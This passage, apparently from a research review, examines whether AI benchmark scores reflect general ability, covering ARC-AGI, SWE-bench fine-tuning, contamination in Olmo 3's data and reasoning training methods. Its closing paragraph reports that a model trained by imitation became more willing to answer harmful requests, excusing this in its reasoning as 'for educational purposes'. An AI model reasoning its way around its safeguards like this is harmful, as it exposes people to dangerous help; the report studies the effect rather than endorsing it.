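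Newly written problems can also be hard by design. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) contains 365 original problems that need only school knowledge, plus 1,095 variants. In one problem, the solver gets fifteen clues about five strangers standing in order of age, and must find the product of all the possible ages of one of them. The best of 26 models, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.8%. Liu and colleagues contrast this with near-perfect scores in mathematics and physics, and conclude that how well models reason depends heavily on the domain.

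The conclusion may be right, but the comparison only weakly supports it. Liu and colleagues removed problems that leading models solved easily, and filtering mathematics problems in the same way would produce low scores in mathematics too. A fair comparison would use everyday and mathematical problems that people find equally hard.

On SWE-bench Verified, memorised repairs raised scores and faulty tests lowered them. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI found faulty tests in about one task in six, so a model that fixed every bug correctly without having seen the original repair might have scored only about 84%.

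Roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If correct repairs always failed on those tasks, a model without inside knowledge could score at most about 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the top model must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. It may have remembered the original repairs or guessed what the tests required. It is also possible that correct repairs didn't always fail, because some of the broken tests were too lenient. Nobody can tell which from the score alone, so one can't simply correct it for the known faults.

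### ARC-AGI and practice on coloured grids

Chollet's ARC benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, guards against memorised answers by giving every puzzle its own rule. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, in which a puzzle may require several rules in sequence. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

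The best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 95% in September 2026, a figure OpenAI reported for its own model. The rise could mean that models became much better at working out new rules, or that they had practised on similar puzzles.

Practice clearly helps on this benchmark. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that the winner among 1,455 teams in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24%. The winners trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, on artificial puzzles and then trained it further during the test.

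The foundation believes that practice also raised the scores of the leading commercial models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could do this without seeing any private test item:

1. The developer asks a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind.
2. The model attempts them, and a program checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats the cycle.

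After a model has trained on millions of puzzles, a new puzzle is likely to resemble one it has practised. The model then has much less to work out during the test, even though it has not seen that exact puzzle.

The foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers, as evidence of exposure. Its reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen ARC material, but this doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of imitations, because ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019 and may be in ordinary web data. The foundation leaves open whether the preparation was intentional.

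The puzzles are also narrow in form. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that in all of them the solver must find the simplest rule that fits the examples, and only one answer is correct.

### Games without instructions

The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small computer games, the first major change of format since 2019, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and nothing moves between turns. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that the block has to reach a certain corner. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

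The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys and flowers, so general knowledge helps little. The designers also tried to make each game different from the rest. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, which have harder and deliberately different mechanics. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the foundation's competition.

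Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this selection, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can complete them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by a middling performer among the people who completed the level. The limit of 1.15 keeps one unusually short solution from dominating the average. Later levels count for more: in a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

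Suppose a model completes the first three of five levels and takes twice as many actions as people on each. Each completed level scores (1/2)² = 0.25, and the game scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. A model that completed all five levels with five times as many actions as people would score only 4%. The percentages are therefore not shares of games solved, and a model can make considerable progress and still score low.

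In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%. Even with such strict scoring, results this low mean the models can have done little more than clumsily complete some early levels. Leading models had improved rapidly on the grid puzzles by then, but hardly any of that progress carried over to the games.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's score

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games for commercial models with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long histories so that the model can build on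 earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to how people used the higher figure. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

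There is a good case for each harness. People playing a game remember what they were just thinking, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning arguably handicaps it unfairly. But comparing models requires testing them under the same conditions, and features designed around one company's models may not suit another's.

In March, the foundation's principle was to exclude harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 from the official results. It had seen that such a harness can help on one game and not on another. With a harness that researchers had designed on three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. The foundation describes the Provider Adapter as containing only memory and no strategy for the games. It is closer to the general improvements that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted companies would build into their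 products.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This presumably refers to the adapter run, since a model that efficient would have scored far above 62.7%. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt says the model has effectively reached human parity on the benchmark and calls it a step change in how efficiently a model learns new environments. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

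### Learning ability or preparation

Kamradt thinks Astra can learn to play a game it has never seen. The private games differ from the public ones by design, and nobody tells Astra the goal. While playing, Astra wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. One would expect this from a system that builds a model of each game and then plans with it.

The other explanation is that the developer prepared the model for a known format. The foundation had released a preview in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's launch. In that time, a developer could have generated thousands of imitation games, much as competitors generated grid puzzles, and used them to train a model in the general routine of trying each key, noting what changes and guessing the goal. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep it out of the official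 results, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

The score of 96.7% without reasoning effort fits this explanation rather well. According to the foundation's account of the grid puzzles, enough practice reduces or removes the need to work things out during the test. The score isn't decisive, though, because Astra still saw the result of every action, and a good general learner might need little extra deliberation for games that people finish in minutes.

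The two explanations also overlap. A model that has practised on thousands of varied games may have learned something useful about exploring any unfamiliar system, such as new software, or it may have learned only how to explore small grids with a few keys. A test in a new format could distinguish these possibilities if developers had no time to prepare for it, but more private games in the same format would hardly help. The first ARC-AGI-3 results came closer to such a test than the later ones because companies had had less time to practise, and the models of March 2026 did very badly. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of Astra.

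### Open problems in mathematics

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark in Epoch AI's FrontierMath series, uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

Two solutions are enough to refute the claim that models can only repeat answers from their training data, if the proofs are correct and no overlooked paper already contains them. An ordinary benchmark can't provide evidence this direct, because somebody wrote down its answers before the test. The 66 failures are weak evidence of any limitation, since mathematicians have failed on the same problems. The result also depends on the budget, and a longer run might have produced more solutions.

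The two solutions are much weaker evidence about breadth of ability. A new proof may combine known methods in a way that nobody had tried, which takes mathematical skill but not necessarily any other kind. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate work wherever they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers during training, and mathematics offers both. The two proofs are therefore compatible with the view that training produces strong but narrow abilities. Evidence against that view would have to show that training a model on mathematics also makes it better at work with no exact check, such as finding the weak clause in a contract.

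## Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own kind of task

The most direct way to find out how far a gain carries is to train a model on one task and see what else it gets better at. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers measure a base model on task A, on tasks that resemble A, and on more distant ones.
2. They train a copy of the model on examples of task A, leaving out the test items.
3. They give the copy the same tests with the same prompts.
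4. They subtract the base model's scores from the copy's.

A fine-tuned copy differs from its base model only in the extra training, so any difference in their scores that is too large to be chance must come from that training. Score differences between two commercial models are harder to explain, because the models may differ in size, data and much else. The comparison with a base model can still mislead, because scores also depend on how a model writes its answers. If training on task A teaches the copy to wrap every answer in extra text, the program that grades task B may be unable to read the answers, and the copy will seem to have lost an ability it still has.

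### Seven models trained for SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified takes 46% of its tasks from Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, reasoned that a model whose programming had really improved through training for SWE-bench should also do better on other work in Django's code. They built three tasks from one version of it:

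- **Generation:** write a missing method (a function that belongs to a class) from its name and a description.
- **Completion:** write the second half of a method, given the first half.
- **Repair:** find and fix the one broken method in a file, given the error messages from failed tests.

Each task has 359 test items, and answers are graded with Django's own tests. The evaluation also includes a more distant test, 341 recent competitive programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench.

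They then tested seven public models that other developers had trained for SWE-bench, mostly by having them imitate records of an agent resolving software issues. (An agent is a model that works in steps, opening files and running commands through a harness.) The table shows each model's change from its base model in percentage points:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
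|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

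SWE-agent-LM-32B made the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified, rising 33.2 points from its base model's 7.0% of tasks resolved to 40.2%. Its generation score rose from 64.1% to 66.6%, but that is nine more methods out of 359 and could well be luck. Its scores fell by 5.0 points on completion, 7.2 on repair and 2.9 on LiveCodeBench. Someone who took the SWE-bench score as a measure of general programming ability would have expected large gains on all four of these other tests.

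The table contains 28 comparisons besides those on SWE-bench itself. The trained models did worse than their base models in 18 of them and better in 10, and no model improved on all four tests. Most of the gains were in generation, where six of the seven models improved slightly. Six models got worse at completion, and six got worse at repair.

Shibaev and colleagues also trained models themselves, so they could control the training data. They took two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained a separate copy of each on each of the three Django tasks. All six copies improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on. On the other tasks, including LiveCodeBench, their scores fell in 13 comparisons and rose in 5.

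The worst of these declines may reflect a narrow habit rather than lost ability. The smaller model's score on generation fell from 52.9% to 19.8% after training on completion. A completion answer must contain only the missing second half of a method, whereas a generation answer must contain the whole method. Shibaev and colleagues attribute the low score to overfitting to the output format.

### Programming skill or skill with a harness

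Formatting errors also explain part of the drop in the public models' scores. On the three Django tasks, the base models averaged 52.4% correct and the trained models 43.1%. When a trained model failed an item that its base model had solved, the cause was a formatting or parsing error 47% of the time and a real mistake in the code the rest of the time. SWE-agent-LM-7B often made formatting errors by wrapping its code in the tags it had learned to use as an agent. Without that model, the average drop would be just under four points.

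The Django tests ran without an agent harness, although most of these models had learned to work inside one. In an appendix, Shibaev and colleagues repeated the generation task with a harness. They gave the model the file's location but not its contents, and allowed it ten steps to find the right place and write the method.

| Model | No harness | Agent harness, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 64.1% | 8.6% |
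| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |

In the harness, SWE-agent-LM-32B beat its base model by 31 points on a task it hadn't trained for, nearly as much as its gain on SWE-bench. So the training carried over to another task, as long as the model could work the way it had practised. The model had learned to find its way around a codebase through a harness, which the base model did very badly, but it hadn't become much better at writing Django methods.

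Shibaev and colleagues take the comparison as support for their conclusion, because the harness only lowered the larger models' scores. Even with 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 63.5%, about the same as the base model when it is shown the file. This is a fair point about programming ability, but people who use coding agents need a model that can operate a harness, and for them the gain is real and extends beyond SWE-bench.

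The study is also limited because its models are small and fairly old, and each had only one attempt at each item. DeepSWE-Preview, which did better than its base model on three of the four tests, started from a newer base model, and its developers trained it by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Because the study includes only one such model, we can't tell which difference mattered.

Shibaev and colleagues also concede that the leading companies' new models usually improve on a broad range of benchmarks, including some unrelated to code. This fits their own tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the earlier GPT-4.1 by 8 to 18 points on all three Django tasks, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on repair. These models differ in far more than their preparation for benchmarks, so we can't conclude that such preparation caused the broad gains. The results do show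 that narrow gains from a small extra round of training don't reliably predict what happens when a company trains a model on everything it can.

*The Benchmark Meaning Gap*, the software company JetBrains' own account of the study, recommends that users choose between models with similar scores by trying them on a set of their daily tasks.

### Training that carried over further

Other coding experiments found wider gains. *MindForge* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on records of an agent rebuilding whole programs from scratch. The trained model beat its base model on all seven other coding benchmarks tested. It gained 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, 5.2 on a version with other programming languages, and 31.0 on a benchmark for translating programs from C to Rust.

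The base model already resolved 68.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so it presumably knew how to use a harness, and at least part of the improvement must have come from something other than learning to use one. But all seven benchmarks involve software engineering, so this is near transfer or a little beyond it.

*Terminal-Universe* (2026) reports a smaller effect from training another 27-billion-weight model on about 10,300 records of software engineering work. The model's average score on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands, rose from 47.0% to 50.0%. The base model's scores varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the gain may be partly luck, although it appeared with two harnesses.

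*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) tested which properties of training records matter by changing one at a time and evaluating the resulting models on 50 easier SWE-bench tasks. Removing the steps in which the agent edits a file caused a large drop. Longer records and more complex training tasks transferred better. Practice at writing documentation inside a large codebase helped with bug repair more than practice at writing short, self-contained programs did, even though bug repair also involves writing code. What the model had to do to reach an answer apparently mattered more than the kind of answer it produced.

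Training on a variety of tasks isn't always enough for a model to handle a new one. In *MatheMagic* (2025), researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights to infer eight kinds of number rule from examples, then tested it on a ninth. It succeeded only when the new rule was exceptionally simple. However, both the model and the number of training tasks were small.

### Equivalents of test items in Olmo 3's data

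In all these experiments, researchers chose what the model would practise, but a model can also get unplanned practice because a large enough corpus will contain exercises equivalent to those in the test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such exercises in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public.

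They count a training item as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes a problem that requires a function to flatten a list of lists. Olmo 3's training data contain different code that does the same job.

To find such pairs, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They processed 1% of the pre-training data and all the data for later training, and picked out the closest matches to each test item. They then used a language model to identify which matches were equivalent to the test item. When they checked 190 pairs themselves, they found that the model missed equivalent pairs more often than it wrongly labeled pairs as equivalent.

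Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one equivalent for 100% of the MBPP problems and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. MBPP consists of beginners' exercises, which recur across textbooks, so equivalents could appear without anyone leaking the benchmark. But the overlap means that MBPP hardly tests whether Olmo 3 can solve an unfamiliar problem. Developers' usual filters catch few equivalents because they look for shared strings of text. The best filter the researchers tried removed only 6.5% of them.

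They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on this benchmark and have since corrected the error.

### Gains on items the model never saw

To measure what equivalents do to a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark into two halves. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or rewritten versions of one half, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. These are some of the results:

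| Training data | Score before | Trained half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries), retold with the same logic | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | TrueDetective: 28.3% to 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1% to 49.5% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | HumanEval: 55.3% to 49.2% |
| MBPP, rewritten | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3% to 67.0% |

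The model gained about 20 points on both halves of the murder mysteries but almost nothing on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on texts that merely resembled the mysteries made little difference, so the shared topic alone doesn't explain the gain.

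Training on exact copies of MBPP problems led to something closer to memorisation: scores rose 16.6 points on the half used for training but only 2.4 on the other half. On ZebraLogic, training on rewritten puzzles barely helped and sometimes lowered scores.

The last row of the table is the exception. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Both benchmarks consist of short Python functions.

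The rise on HumanEval may be more informative than the flat scores on the other related benchmarks, which are poor tests of transfer. TrueDetective is so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scores barely above guessing (28% against 24%), and a model that can hardly do a test may improve without its score showing it. ARC-Challenge, which is unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, contains school science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval was the only closely related benchmark on which the model already did reasonably well. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that their flat results are only weak evidence against transfer, and advise using related benchmarks on which the model scores well above chance.

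They also tested a smaller amount of contamination. From the search for MBPP equivalents, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given test item, so they mixed four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through the data, the three models they tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out mysteries than copies trained on the ordinary examples alone.

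The rate is "realistic" only in a limited sense, because it comes from beginners' programming exercises, and Olmo 3's data contained no equivalents of the mysteries. One example in twenty was now a murder mystery, which is a lot of practice at one kind of puzzle. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the uncontaminated copy got worse.

### Why a held-out half can't reveal narrowness

Comparing scores on the trained half of a benchmark with scores on a held-out half, which the model has never seen, shows only whether the model remembers particular items. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems raised scores on the trained half far more than on the held-out half, which revealed the memorisation. On the mysteries there was no such difference, so an evaluator could easily conclude that the model had become better at reasoning.

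The conclusion doesn't follow, because both halves were made in the same way. A program generated the MuSR mysteries from diagrams of who did what, and a language model turned them into stories. A model that practises on 125 of these stories could learn where the decisive clue usually appears, which would help just as much with the next 125. The score of 86% is therefore a sound estimate of how the model would do on more mysteries from the same generator, but not on a novelist's detective story.

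Comparing a model's scores on the two halves can show whether it memorised the items, but the held-out half can still miss score inflation, as the parallel form did in the district in Koretz's 1991 study. An evaluator therefore also needs a second benchmark that measures the same ability but comes from a different source, to check whether what the model learned extends beyond the first benchmark.

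### Traces in the weights

Some researchers have tried to detect narrow training from a model's weights, without a second test. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model (0.6 billion weights) from scratch. One copy received varied data throughout. For the first half of training, another copy received a tenth of the data, repeated ten times, and another received texts that a language model had rewritten in more common words and simpler forms. Both then switched to varied data.

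A language model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. For each matrix, Zou and colleagues calculated an exponent that summarises how its values are structured, and checked whether the exponent was in a range commonly associated with well-trained models. At the end of training, 78.6% of the matrices were in this range for the copy with varied data, 81.3% for the copy with repeated data and 77.2% for the copy with simplified data. The researchers conclude, partly from more detailed measurements, that losing variety does more lasting damage than repetition.

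This is weak evidence about benchmarks. The difference between varied and simplified data was 1.4 points, while changing only the speed of learning on the same varied data lowered the share to 61.2%. The repeated and simplified texts stood in for benchmark-like data, and the main results for these copies of the model are statistics about their weights rather than task scores.

Zou and colleagues did report scores for another experiment, in which they removed repeated instructions from a model's training data. The model improved on four of five groups of benchmarks, but the share of its matrices in the good range fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. That share evidently doesn't track ability closely enough to replace a second test.

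They also compared public models that process both pictures and text. One, AndesVL, matched a rival at reading documents (96.0% against 95.3%) but scored 27.1% on a visual mathematics test where the rival scored 51.6%. Narrow training could explain this gap, but so could many other differences between the models.

### Equal preparation for old and new models

Developers rarely disclose how much they have trained their models on a benchmark's kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to estimate the effect of this training without that information. They split 56 base models (here meaning models straight from pre-training) into older and newer groups at November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding questions and answers to the pre-training data or choosing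 the data by their effect on benchmark scores.

Newer models may also be better because their developers used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the scores with the formula

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the computing power used in pre-training. Below the threshold c, models only guess, and above it their accuracy rises with the logarithm of C at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is a newer model's advantage over an older one with the same computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. If an older model solved 40% of the GSM8K problems, one would expect a newer model with the same computing power to solve about 59%.

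The researchers then prepared all 56 models in the same way, fine-tuning them on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and some went from chance-level scores to well above chance. Afterwards, θ was close to zero on both benchmarks, so newer models no longer had a detectable advantage.

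Two further experiments support the explanation that newer models had simply been trained more on this kind of task. When the researchers gave extra training to only one group of older models, that group gained a similar advantage over the untrained ones. When they gave all the models the same training, the advantage disappeared.

The researchers also changed the question format. In MMLU's usual format, the model is given four options and outputs the letter of the right one. In the alternative format, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without using letters. The newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared in this format. Conversely, on two benchmarks that normally use the alternative format, newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. The newer models had apparently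 become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge, and this improvement didn't require memorising test items.

The case of GSM8K is less clear. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format of a test. If the newer models had learned more mathematics in pre-training, that much fine-tuning could have let the older ones catch up, and θ would still vanish. The result therefore shows that the newer models' advantage was easy to reproduce, but not that it was never a real advantage in mathematics.

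The finding is also limited to models with at most 70 billion parameters from the first years of large language models, and it concerns progress for a given amount of computing power, not overall progress. It therefore doesn't show that today's models owe their lead to training on test tasks. But a 19-point gap between two models can disappear once both have had the same training on the test task, and this equal training also changed the models' ranking, sometimes by a lot.

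### Cheating, practice or teaching

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had done so were better prepared. The organisers still allowed everyone to train at altitude afterwards, and it came to be seen as a good way to train. The researchers would likewise rather give every model the same practice than try to detect and punish training on the test task.

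The comparison fits the multiple-choice format well. Just as thin air has little to do with which runner is faster at sea level, naming the right letter has little to do with a model's knowledge, and practice removes both obstacles. Some of the older models were guessing on MMLU although they had the knowledge to do better, which is the kind of hidden competence Firestone described, so training on the test task made their scores more accurate. The problem comes from comparing a model that has practised the task with one that hasn't.

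Training on copies of the test items is different, because the score then overstates how well the model does even on new items of the same kind. After training on exact copies of some MBPP problems, Olmo 3 solved 63.0% of those problems and 48.8% of the rest. A developer who published the higher figure would mislead people, even if the copies got into the training data by accident.

When people want the test task itself done, training on it teaches the model a useful skill. A company that needs bugs fixed benefits from a model trained to fix bugs, and has no reason to mind that it got worse at completing half-written methods. The developer is wrong only if it advertises the model as a better programmer overall.

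Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work, that narrowness hardly matters if developers can train models on every common task. They call the objection valid, but ask developers to disclose when a model does well because it has practised similar tasks. They also doubt that even perfect coverage of familiar tasks would in practice match the ability to handle unfamiliar ones. This doubt matters most for tasks that nobody can list in advance, such as handling a customer's complaint about software that only one company uses. For these, developers would have to hope that practice on many other tasks produces a more general ability.

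## Reasoning training and the number of training tasks

A developer who can't list the tasks a model will face can still choose how to train it and how many different tasks to train it on. Researchers have varied both. Most of their experiments train open-weight models to reason, which here means working through a problem in writing before answering. The training problems usually come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The tests then cover coding, science, conversation or other work.

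### Learning from attempts and from worked solutions

In supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model imitates complete solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it has to produce the solutions itself:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight or sixteen, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program checks each final answer, or runs tests if the solution is code, and scores it 1 or 0. It ignores the reasoning.
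3. The training program compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It makes every token of an above-average solution more probable, and every token of a below-average one less probable.
5. The updated model moves on to new problems.

A common method, GRPO, measures the difference in step 3 in standard deviations:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

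Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Reinforcement learning therefore only adjusts the odds of things the model already writes. Imitation can teach the model phrases and steps it would rarely have produced, which makes imitation more powerful but also more likely to disturb other abilities.

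### Mathematics training and other abilities

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that their developers had tuned for reasoning. It used four mathematics benchmarks, four benchmarks of other reasoning, such as coding and science, and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. It calculated a transferability index for each model by dividing the model's average relative gain on the other benchmarks by its average relative gain in mathematics. If a model's mathematics scores rose by 50% and its other scores by 10%, its index would be 20%.

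They report that most models failed to carry their gains to other domains. This is clearest on tasks that need little reasoning, where all nine of the listed models trained by imitation got worse, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning improved. On the other reasoning tasks, eight of the nine imitation models improved, though usually by much less than in mathematics. The models trained by reinforcement learning had no consistent advantage on these tasks. Among models with 32 billion weights, the one trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 15.8%, and the three imitation models had 13.4% to 16.8%.

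These models differ in many ways besides their training method, so Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning using only the final answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
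|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two copies scored similarly in mathematics and science but very differently elsewhere, so a developer who looked only at AIME would have missed most of the difference. This is good evidence that the training method can affect how broadly a model improves.

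The copy trained by imitation seems to have picked up habits that suit mathematics and used them everywhere. When Huan and colleagues asked it for a resignation email, it produced 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 from the other copy. Many of the 158 were words used in reasoning about a problem, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* accepted at ICML 2026 attributes the transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts. On this account, supervised learning can also produce transfer if the model trains on solutions it generated itself.

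The comparison has some weaknesses. The imitation copy trained with a learning rate fifty times as high, which is normal for that method but means the copies differ in more than their training method. It also scored only 2.3% on HaluEval, where guessing whether a text contains invented facts should give about 50%. This suggests that the grading program couldn't find an answer in most of what the model wrote.

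### Dip and recovery

The imitation copy also went through its training problems only one and a half times. Ren, Wang and colleagues suspected that this was too little (*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, 2026). They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, they found much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. As they continued for eight passes, scores on several other benchmarks fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

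The next table gives the final results of a one-pass and an eight-pass schedule. Both updated the weights 640 times, but the eight-pass schedule used larger batches and so processed eight times as many examples.

| Benchmark | Base model | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 48.0% | 66.0% |
| GPQA | 44.1% | 46.8% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 59.8% | 68.9% |

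After one pass through its training data, a model learning mathematics by imitation had barely improved in science and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved by 19 points in science and nearly 5 in following instructions, so stopping after one pass would have hidden these gains. Early in training, the model was apparently copying the style of careful reasoning without having learned to reason carefully, and its answers became very long and kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later they became shorter and more accurate.

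Some of the improvement comes from repetition. With the same amount of computation, eight passes through 2,500 problems beat one pass through 20,000 on nearly every benchmark. Eight passes through the full set did better still on most of them. Training can also go on too long. Scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, after sixteen passes with a high, constant learning rate.

The solutions used for training mattered as much as the training schedule. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on a mathematics dataset with poorer solutions, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training it to imitate long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, improved its performance in mathematics, science and programming. Its AIME score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Countdown contains almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so Ren and colleagues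 think the model learned general procedures from it, such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails.

This is some of the best evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but part of the breadth may come from the much more thoroughly trained model that wrote the solutions, whose way of reasoning may carry over to any subject. The experiment also doesn't show that imitation matches reinforcement learning, because Ren and colleagues tried longer training only with imitation. One unwelcome broad effect was that the model became more willing to answer harmful requests, justifying this in its reasoning with phrases such as "for educational purposes".

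### Losses in unseen agent environments

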